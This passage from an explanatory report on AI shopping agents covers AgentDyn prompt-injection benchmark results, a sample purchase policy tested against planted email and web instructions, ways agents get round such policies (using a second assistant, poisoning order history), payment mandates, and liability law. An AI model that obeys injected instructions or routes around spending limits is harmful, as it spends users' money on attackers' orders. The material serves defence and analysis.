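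AgentDyn has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases, divided between shopping, managing software projects and daily life. Every task requires the agent to adapt its plan and follow at least one outside instruction. The shopping agent has 39 tools, covering a shop, email, a bank, websites, files and a calendar. Its tasks take 9.3 steps on average and use about four applications.

The table shows GPT-4o's results in per cent. The utility figures come from runs without an attack. The overall figures are averages of the three groups of tasks.

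| Defence | Utility, overall | Attack success, overall | Utility, shopping | Attack success, shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 37.8 | 50 | 25.0 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3 | 31.2 | 50 | 19.4 |
| Spotlighting | 55.0 | 27.6 | 40 | 24.4 |
| PromptGuard2 (filter) | 60.0 | 27.2 | 50 | 9.4 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5 | 0.0 |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Tool Filter | 8.3 | 4.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
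| Progent | 6.7 | 1.7 | 0 | 0.6 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15 | 0.0 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks with this or any other model in the study. DRIFT gave the best result among the stricter defences, but it completed only three of the 20 shopping tasks, compared with ten for the unprotected agent.

Most attacks still worked despite the reminders. PromptGuard2 looks better when there is no attack, but it discards the whole tool result when it finds something suspicious. Under attack, this cut GPT-4o's utility in the shop from 50 to 6.1 per cent. An attacker could use this to stop purchases without getting the agent to buy anything.

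Meta's SecAlign model completed 55 per cent of tasks overall and obeyed the attacker in 9 per cent of cases, which AgentDyn describes as a more practical balance. However, the attack text was a blunt command, the type that SecAlign was trained to resist. The model did badly when emails falsely stated that the user had given permission.

According to AgentDyn, Progent collapsed because the model that writes its policies struggles to choose the right permissions from a large set of tools. The mistakes accumulate over a long task until almost every useful tool is blocked. The study cites Progent under an earlier title, so it may have tested an older version than the one described above.

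The researchers also told every agent to finish its tasks without asking the user for confirmation, because agents kept stopping to ask, which lowered their scores. Real products ask before most purchases. Asking the user might let agents complete some tasks that a strict defence blocks, and stop some attacks that a looser one misses.

How much DRIFT reduces the number of tasks completed also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent completed six shopping tasks with DRIFT and seven without it, and DRIFT cut the attack success rate from 15 to 1.1 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent completed one task with DRIFT and 11 without it. DRIFT provided no measurable benefit for that model because no shopping attack had succeeded against it even without protection.

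GPT-5.1 also did well without a defence, obeying the attack in 1.7 per cent of shopping cases. The researchers suspect that newer models had been trained on this widely used attack text. When they wrote attacks to suit each scenario, the overall rates were still low, at 5.6 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AgentDyn therefore gives better evidence of the drawbacks of defences than of how much protection a new model needs.

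ROPE appeared after AgentDyn and did much better on it. With GPT-4o, it completed 45 per cent of tasks overall, and 0.3 per cent of attacks succeeded. Three of ROPE's five authors also worked on AgentDyn, so a test by another group would be more convincing. Most of the shopping tasks are also more precise than the party request. Ma and colleagues class 16 of the 20 as fully specified and only one as action-open.

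### A policy for the party

No single method suits the party request, but a developer could combine several. The policy below uses the limits suggested earlier: food, drink and tableware up to 60 dollars, delivered to the user's home by Friday. It borrows the idea of restricted data types from Jacob and colleagues, and that of verified senders from ROPE. The software applies the first matching line.

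```
BEFORE OPENING THE MAILBOX, the user agrees to:
    goods    = food, drink, tableware
    budget   = 60 dollars in total
    address  = home
    deadline = Friday
    people   = partner (verified address)

FOR EACH EMAIL, read separately:
    the reader returns only a type of goods and a quantity
    the software adds the verified sender

TO PLACE AN ORDER:
    no request from the user or people covers an item -> BLOCK, report
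    an item is not in goods                           -> ASK the user
    anything goes to an address other than home       -> ASK the user
    delivery would be after the deadline              -> ASK the user
    total spending would exceed the budget            -> ASK the user
    the cart holds items from before this task        -> ASK the user
    otherwise                                         -> ALLOW

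TO CHANGE ANYTHING ELSE:
    add or remove this task's own items in the cart   -> ALLOW
    any other change to the account                   -> BLOCK
```

The reader model picks the type of goods from a fixed list, which also includes "gift card" and "other". It handles each email separately so that the stranger's message can't affect how it reads the partner's. The software, not the model, attaches the sender's name. The shopper then receives "tableware, one pack, partner", without any of the text of the emails.

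| Event | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The partner asks for the 12-dollar plates | Allowed | The order is within every limit |
| The stranger asks for a 200-dollar gift card | Blocked and reported | The stranger is not on the list |
| The partner asks for a gift card for the host | Referred to the user | A gift card is not in the agreed goods |
| A product page tells the agent to add headphones | Blocked and reported | Nobody on the list asked for them |
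| The agent chooses plates that cost 75 dollars | Referred to the user | The order exceeds the budget |
| The agent tries to change the account password | Blocked | The policy does not permit it |
| The host, who is not on the list, asks for lemonade | Blocked and reported | The policy wrongly treats the host as a stranger |

The last case is a nuisance, but the user can add the host to the list after seeing the report. Balloons also trigger a question under the policy, because they count as "other". A user who dislikes such questions could allow decorations as well.

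### Where the policy fails

Some bad purchases fit within the limits. A dishonest seller could use false reviews to steer the agent to poor-quality plates that cost 48 dollars. The policy allows the order because the partner asked for plates and the price is within the budget. A thief who controls the partner's account could have the agent send unwanted food to the user's house, although the thief would make little profit from it.

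The policy also relies on information from other companies. The mail provider has to check who sent each message and pass the result to the software that enforces the policy, and the shop has to classify its products correctly. If a seller can list a gift card as tableware, a deceived shopper could buy it under the partner's request for plates, as long as it costs no more than 60 dollars and the code goes to the user.

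Limits are harder to enforce on websites designed for people, where the agent's only command may be to click a button. A policy that looked for a checkout command would have missed the one-click order that Claude in Chrome placed by mistake. The software enforcing the policy would have to recognise what each button does, or the shop would have to enforce the limits itself.

An agent can also bypass the policy by using another assistant, as Atlas did with Amazon's Rufus, because a message to Rufus looks like ordinary text rather than a checkout. ROPE has the same weakness with messages to people. In one test, it let an agent send a colleague a harmful link because the user had named the colleague and the check didn't cover the message's content.

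The policy for the party would block a message to Rufus only if its software recognised the message as a way to change the account. ROPE's guarantee similarly holds only if its list includes every command and field that can do harm. But shops add features, which can make the list incomplete. It is safer to block every command that isn't on a list of permitted ones, as Progent does, although the agent will then sometimes be unable to use a harmless new feature.

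Blocking messages between assistants is not enough to prevent unauthorised purchases if the user has connected two of them to the same shop. Suppose the first assistant follows the party policy, while the second handles the weekly groceries with a 300-dollar limit. The first could put an item in the cart before asking the user about it, and the second could check out before the user answers, without either assistant breaking its own rules.

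The second assistant can also make the first one's trust checks less reliable. If a planted instruction leads the second assistant to buy a gift card, the card's product number appears in the order history, which ROPE treats as the user's own record. ROPE protects such records by checking what its own agent writes to them, but it has no control over a different company's assistant. The next time a stranger asks for that card, the first assistant could treat the product number as trusted.

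Closing these gaps requires enforcing the limits on the shop account, where all the orders arrive. The shop could keep a separate cart for each assistant and mark which purchases the customer made in person. Walmart's planned agent profiles would at least show each agent's purchases separately. Until shops offer such controls, the simplest protection is to connect only one assistant to any shop account that has a saved card.

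## What can payment systems stop, and who bears the loss?

The bank, the card network and any digital wallet handle the payment, so they, like the shop, could refuse the stranger's gift card without relying on the agent's judgement. But they know little about the order. A card payment request normally includes the shop's name, its line of business and the amount, but not the goods, so the bank can't distinguish a 200-dollar gift card from 200 dollars of groceries bought at the same supermarket.

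### Spending caps, restricted cards and bank checks

If the user gives the agent a prepaid card with 60 dollars on it, the payment for the stranger's gift card fails because it exceeds the balance, even if the agent has classed it as a party expense. A 50-dollar gift card would still go through, and several would go through if the limit applied to each payment instead of the total.

The payment company Ecommpay surveyed more than 1,750 consumers in five European countries, and 44.3 per cent said they would limit an agent to 100 euros or less (Albu, 2026, *Ecommpay report key takeaways*). Only 13.9 per cent would trust an agent to complete a purchase, so most of these limits are hypothetical.

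A single-use card number works for only one payment, and a merchant-locked card works at only one shop. Both greatly reduce the harm from a fake shop that steals card details, because the thief can't spend the number elsewhere. Neither stops an agent from following an emailed instruction to buy a gift card if the shop where the user wanted to buy plates also sells gift cards.

In the EU and the UK, a bank must usually check that the customer is behind an online payment by asking for two kinds of proof, such as possession of the customer's phone and a fingerprint. EU rules also require the bank to tie the approval to one amount and one payee, and to show the customer both. For the party order, the user would see a charge of 212 dollars from the usual shop, but not the list of goods or the address that will receive the gift card code. Banks can skip the check for some small payments, for payments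 to shops the customer has marked as trusted, and in some other cases. US law has no general requirement of this kind.

### Google's protocol, step by step

A mandate is a signed record of what a user has allowed an agent to buy, and a shop or payment company can check it. Google built its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) around mandates and published it in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 organisations.

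The user's device uses a secret key it holds to compute a digital signature from the exact contents of the record. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if a single character of the record has changed.

When the user is there to approve the purchase, the protocol as first published works roughly like this:

1. The user tells the agent what they want, and the software records the request as an "intent mandate".
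2. The agent finds the goods. The shop assembles a cart and signs it, which commits the shop to those items at that price.
3. The user's device shows the cart on a trusted screen. If the user approves, the device signs the cart, and the result is a "cart mandate".
4. A separate "payment mandate" goes to the card network and the bank. It tells them that an agent took part and whether the user was present.
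5. The companies handling the payment check the mandates. The bank can still ask the user to authenticate, or refuse the payment.
6. The parties keep the records in case of a dispute.

If the user won't be there for the purchase, they sign the intent mandate in advance. It sets conditions such as a price limit and a deadline, and the agent can then complete a purchase that meets them. As with the party policy, the limits are set before the agent starts shopping, and the agent should draft the terms before it reads the mail. The limits protect the user only if they are narrow. "What we need for Saturday's party, up to 250 dollars" would allow the gift card as well as the plates.

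### What a valid signature proves

A valid cart mandate proves that the user's key signed this exact cart. If a deceived agent adds a gift card after the user has approved the plates, the cart no longer matches the signature, so the payment should fail.

The agent is more likely to add the gift card before the user approves anything. The user glances at the $212 total and presses the button, and the device signs the cart. Every later check succeeds because the user did approve this cart. The signature doesn't prove that the user read the list or knew that a stranger had asked for the gift card.

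It can even make a dispute harder for the user, since the shop now has strong evidence that the user approved the gift card. A user who had signed limits in advance, allowing only tableware up to 60 dollars, would be in a better position because the same records would show that somebody had accepted an order outside those limits.

A signature on a cart doesn't prove that the shop is honest either. The trade magazine The Green Sheet reports that the scam-detection service Ask Silver found fraudulent websites imitating established British retailers among ChatGPT's recommended shopping results. The magazine argues that the payment industry has invested heavily in verifying agents but given far less attention to verifying merchants.

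Independent security tests of these protocols are scarce. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested a shopping agent that its researchers had built on AP2 and run on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Malicious prompts changed how the agent ranked products and got it to reveal sensitive user data. Both attacks work on the agent before the user signs anything, so neither requires a forged signature. The test did not involve a mailbox, so it does not show how often an email would get a gift card into a signed cart.

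The table shows how the controls would deal with three bad orders, assuming that the user's usual shop sells gift cards.

| Control | Stranger's 200-dollar gift card | A 50-dollar gift card | 12-dollar plates sent to a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 60 dollars in total | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Card locked to the usual shop | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Bank authentication | The user sees the shop and the total | The user sees the shop and the total | The bank may skip the check |
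| Signed cart | Allowed if the user approves it | Allowed if the user approves it | Allowed if the user approves it |
| Signed limits on goods, price and address | Blocked if somebody compares the order with them | Blocked on the same condition | Blocked on the same condition |

### How the other schemes differ

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol concentrates on the checkout, whereas Google is building a broad framework, according to an expert cited in American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*. The protocol's main protection is the limited payment token described earlier, which also works for only one seller. A token for up to 212 dollars at the right shop will still pay for the gift card, because it limits the payment and not the goods.

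Visa and Mastercard are both building systems around stand-in card numbers (tokens), authenticated agents and transactions the customer has permitted, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce*. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its requests so that the shop can distinguish it from an unknown bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them their own tokens. These measures would stop an impostor, but the agent in the party example is genuine, so it would pass the identity check and then order the gift card.

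Mastercard also has a scheme, Agent Pay for Machines, for services that agents buy from one another. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* reports that the company expects these payments to be very fast, very numerous and very small. Nobody could approve each one by hand, so protection would depend almost entirely on limits set beforehand.

### A saved card on an ordinary website

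An agent that clicks through a shop's website and pays with the saved card may use none of these schemes. The shop charges the card as if the customer had placed the order, without a mandate or an agent's token, and the bank may receive no sign that software placed it. The bank's card limits and alerts still work.

The shop's fraud checks may work less well because many of them look at browsing behaviour and typing patterns, which become less reliable when software does the shopping, according to the Ecommpay report. Schemes that recognise agents can't help if the agent doesn't identify itself. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and that Meta never told it that Muse would use its store (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

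### Is the user's permission enough?

The dispute over Muse raises the question of whether a customer may send an agent into a shop that doesn't want it. Amazon had already taken that question to court in November 2025, when it sued Perplexity over Comet. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Comet from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's.

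The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended that order on 16 March, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), and overturned it on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that the August decision was the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

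The outcome of the appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. When Comet shops, it sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Perplexity compared this to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon argued that the agent acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity should be responsible for the agent's actions.

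In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) agreed with Perplexity that, on the evidence so far, the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon with the agent's help. He reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" gains access without permission, which means a person, and that the agent is a tool. He added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

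Amazon had also argued that Comet put its store at risk. Smith considered the evidence limited, partly because only one of the security risks in the expert declaration involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Zenity presented its attack on an Amazon cart that same week in August, but the attack used another company's browser.

The court didn't decide whether the user's permission is enough to authorise access, because it found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. Smith also wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and that the ruling did not settle whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions under other kinds of claim.

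Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin says the complaint, like the block on Muse, rests on contract law instead of hacking law. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that by 1 December the trial judge had dismissed part of the amended case but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. The case is therefore still open, and no injunction from it currently keeps Comet out of the store.

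A shop can block an agent without winning in court. Amazon began blocking Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. In the message shown to customers, Amazon calls Muse an unauthorised agent and cites its Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". A customer who bypasses such a block could find it harder to get a goodwill refund if the agent buys the wrong thing.

### Who pays in the United States?

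If the stranger has spent the gift card code and the shop refuses a refund, the user's position depends on which of two claims they can truthfully make to the bank.

The easier claim is "I never allowed this agent", which would apply if a thief had stolen the user's shop password and connected their own agent. The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to 50 dollars. The thief's purchase fits the definition of unauthorised use in Regulation Z, which implements the act: use by another person who has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and from which the cardholder receives no benefit.

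Debit cards come under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E, where the customer's liability depends more on how quickly they report the problem. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it can lose at most 50 dollars. After that the limit rises to 500 dollars. If an unauthorised payment appears on a statement and the customer doesn't report it within 60 days after the bank sends that statement, they can lose everything taken after the 60 days that an earlier report would have prevented.

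In the party example, the user has to say, "I allowed it and it was deceived". They received no benefit from the gift card, so that part of the definition is met, but the bank could dispute whose purchase it was. It could adopt the Ninth Circuit's view of the agent as a tool and conclude that the user bought the gift card with it. The user could reply that the stranger, who had no authority, was the one using the tool. The ruling doesn't settle this because it concerned only the meaning of "access" in hacking law.

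Even if a court treated someone other than the user as the buyer, apparent authority could defeat a credit card claim. Under this doctrine, a person can be responsible for what someone else does in their name if their own conduct gave the other side good reason to believe they had allowed it. A user who signs an agent in to a shop with a saved card has arguably given such a reason.

But the doctrine was developed for human agents. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. The official commentary on Regulation Z leaves the question of authority to state and other applicable law, so courts in different states may decide it differently.

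Regulation E's definition of an unauthorised payment mentions only actual authority, which favours debit card users, but it excludes payments by a person to whom the customer gave the card, code or other means of access. If that person exceeds their instructions, the official commentary makes the customer fully liable until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The commentary's examples are a family member and a co-worker. If a court treated the agent's provider in the same way, the user would have to pay the 200 dollars.

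The commentary counts a payment as unauthorised if somebody obtained the means of access by fraud. But the stranger never had the user's card or password, and only influenced software that could use them.

The user might also argue that there was no valid sale, but the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, makes that difficult. It allows an "electronic agent" to form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a company's automated system, but only if the system gave them no chance to correct them. This exception is hard to use here because most shops show the order before taking payment, and because the mistake came from the user's own software.

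A credit card customer can separately dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. They normally have 60 days from the first statement that shows the charge. The shop would probably answer that it sent the code to the address on the order. The customer could say that neither they nor anyone they had chosen accepted it. The dispute may be worth trying, but it is far from certain to succeed.

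The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, sees potential gaps in how both federal acts cover agents' purchases, but has not called for immediate new rules. Aaron Painter of Nametag told Kiplinger that banks consider customers responsible for a purchase if they authorised the AI to act. That is a common starting point but not a settled rule, and no US court appears to have decided a case like the party example.

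### Who pays in the UK and the EU?

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way they had agreed with their bank. Otherwise, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. If a card was lost, stolen or misused, the bank can make the customer bear up to 50 euros of the loss in the EU or 35 pounds in the UK, or all of it if the customer was grossly negligent. Customers must report an unauthorised payment without undue delay once they know about it, and within 13 months at the latest.

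These rules work well when a customer says they never allowed the agent to act. The bank has to prove that somebody authenticated the payment correctly, and a record that the card was used does not necessarily prove consent.

When an agent has been deceived, who bears the loss depends largely on how the payment was approved. If the user approved 212 dollars with a fingerprint, they consented to pay that amount to that shop, even though they misunderstood what they were buying. If the agent used a saved card and the bank didn't ask the user to approve the payment, the user can argue that they never consented to it. If that argument succeeds and the bank should have required strong authentication, the user generally bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently. But the bank could reply that the user consented in advance by connecting the agent, or was grossly negligent in letting it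 use the account.

The Consumer Credit Act 1974 also covers credit cards in the UK. It protects a cardholder from losses caused by another person who is not acting, "or to be treated as acting", as the cardholder's agent. This raises the same questions as in American law about whether software can be an agent, and whose agent it is if it follows a stranger's instructions.

Two well-known British protections are unlikely to help with the gift card. For purchases over £100 and up to £30,000, the same act lets customers claim from the card company if the seller breaks the contract. That would help against a fake shop, but a real shop that delivered the gift card as ordered has not broken the contract. Banks must reimburse many victims of bank transfer scams, but the scheme excludes card payments.

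UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, has told the Financial Conduct Authority that AI intermediaries may soon be able to make purchases for consumers, according to The Payments Association. Neither the EU directive nor the 2017 regulations mention such agents.

The table gives the likely result for each claim. It assumes that the user reports the purchase promptly.

| What the user can truthfully say | US credit card | US debit card | UK and EU |
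|---|---|---|---|
| "I never allowed this agent" | The user loses at most 50 dollars | The user usually loses at most 50 dollars | The bank normally refunds all or nearly all of it |
| "I allowed it and it misunderstood me" | The user probably pays | The user probably pays | The user probably pays |
| "I allowed it and it was deceived" | Unsettled | Unsettled, with a risk of full liability | Unsettled, and harder if the user approved the payment |

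Whichever claim applies, ConsumerAffairs advises customers to describe accurately what they authorised and what the agent did. Users will damage an otherwise reasonable claim if they say they have never heard of the agent when their account shows that they connected it.

### Shops' terms and American Express's promise

While the law remains unclear, companies are writing their own rules. *You Should Remember This Warning When Using An AI Shopping Agent* (Street, 2026) reports that the American retailer Target has changed its terms so that a purchase by an approved agent counts as the customer's own. Target does not guarantee that the agent "will act exactly as you intend", and expects customers to check what it does. It also tells them not to use unapproved agents.

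Such terms would make it hard to get the 200 dollars back from Target. A shop's terms cannot cancel federal limits on liability for unauthorised card payments, so the customer would keep their rights against the bank. The bank could still cite the terms as evidence that the customer had accepted responsibility for the agent.

American Express announced in April 2026 that it "will protect eligible customers from charges related to AI agent error", CBS News reports. The cover applies to specified agents, and Amex plans to verify an agent's identity when it makes a purchase. Customers therefore may not be covered if an unlisted agent buys something on a website with a saved Amex card.

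The word "error" is also ambiguous. An agent that orders plates in the wrong size has clearly made an error. Buying a gift card because of a fraudulent email is arguably an error too, but Amex could treat the loss as the result of a scam. Before relying on the cover, a cardholder should ask Amex whether it would count such a purchase as an error, and whether the cover still applies if they approved the order themselves.

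Kiplinger describes Amex as the only card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. According to American Banker, Amex's chief executive, Stephen Squeri, wrote in a letter to shareholders that the industry must still overcome challenges with identity, authorisation, fraud risk and liability.

### What the banks propose

Six banks want clearer rules for sharing such losses. ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published a joint paper, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, on 22 September 2026. The paper criticises "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" and dispute procedures that leave out some of the companies involved, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

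*Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (InfoCom, 2026), the fullest press account of the proposal, reports that six banks have proposed five principles for safe purchases through AI agents, covering transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability. The banks say customers should be able to control what they have authorised, and companies should keep records that others can check, showing the customer's instructions, identity and intention. They also say liability should reflect where risks and errors enter the transaction.

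The principles are voluntary and have no timetable, so a customer cannot rely on them in a dispute. The banks plan a further paper on how to put the principles into practice, according to The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles*. The banks have a financial interest in the outcome, since a rule that makes whoever caused the error bear the loss would often move that loss away from the bank.

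For the gift card, that rule would point first to the company that runs the agent, because its software treated a stranger's email as part of the user's request. The company could reply that the request was too loose, or that the shop should have questioned a gift card sent to an unfamiliar address. In the Ecommpay survey, nearly 39 per cent of European consumers thought AI companies should be responsible for losses from fraud, and almost 24 per cent chose banks and payment providers. But an ordinary card dispute involves the customer, the shop and their banks, so the user would have to pursue the AI company separately for the 200 dollars unless it has promised to cover the loss.
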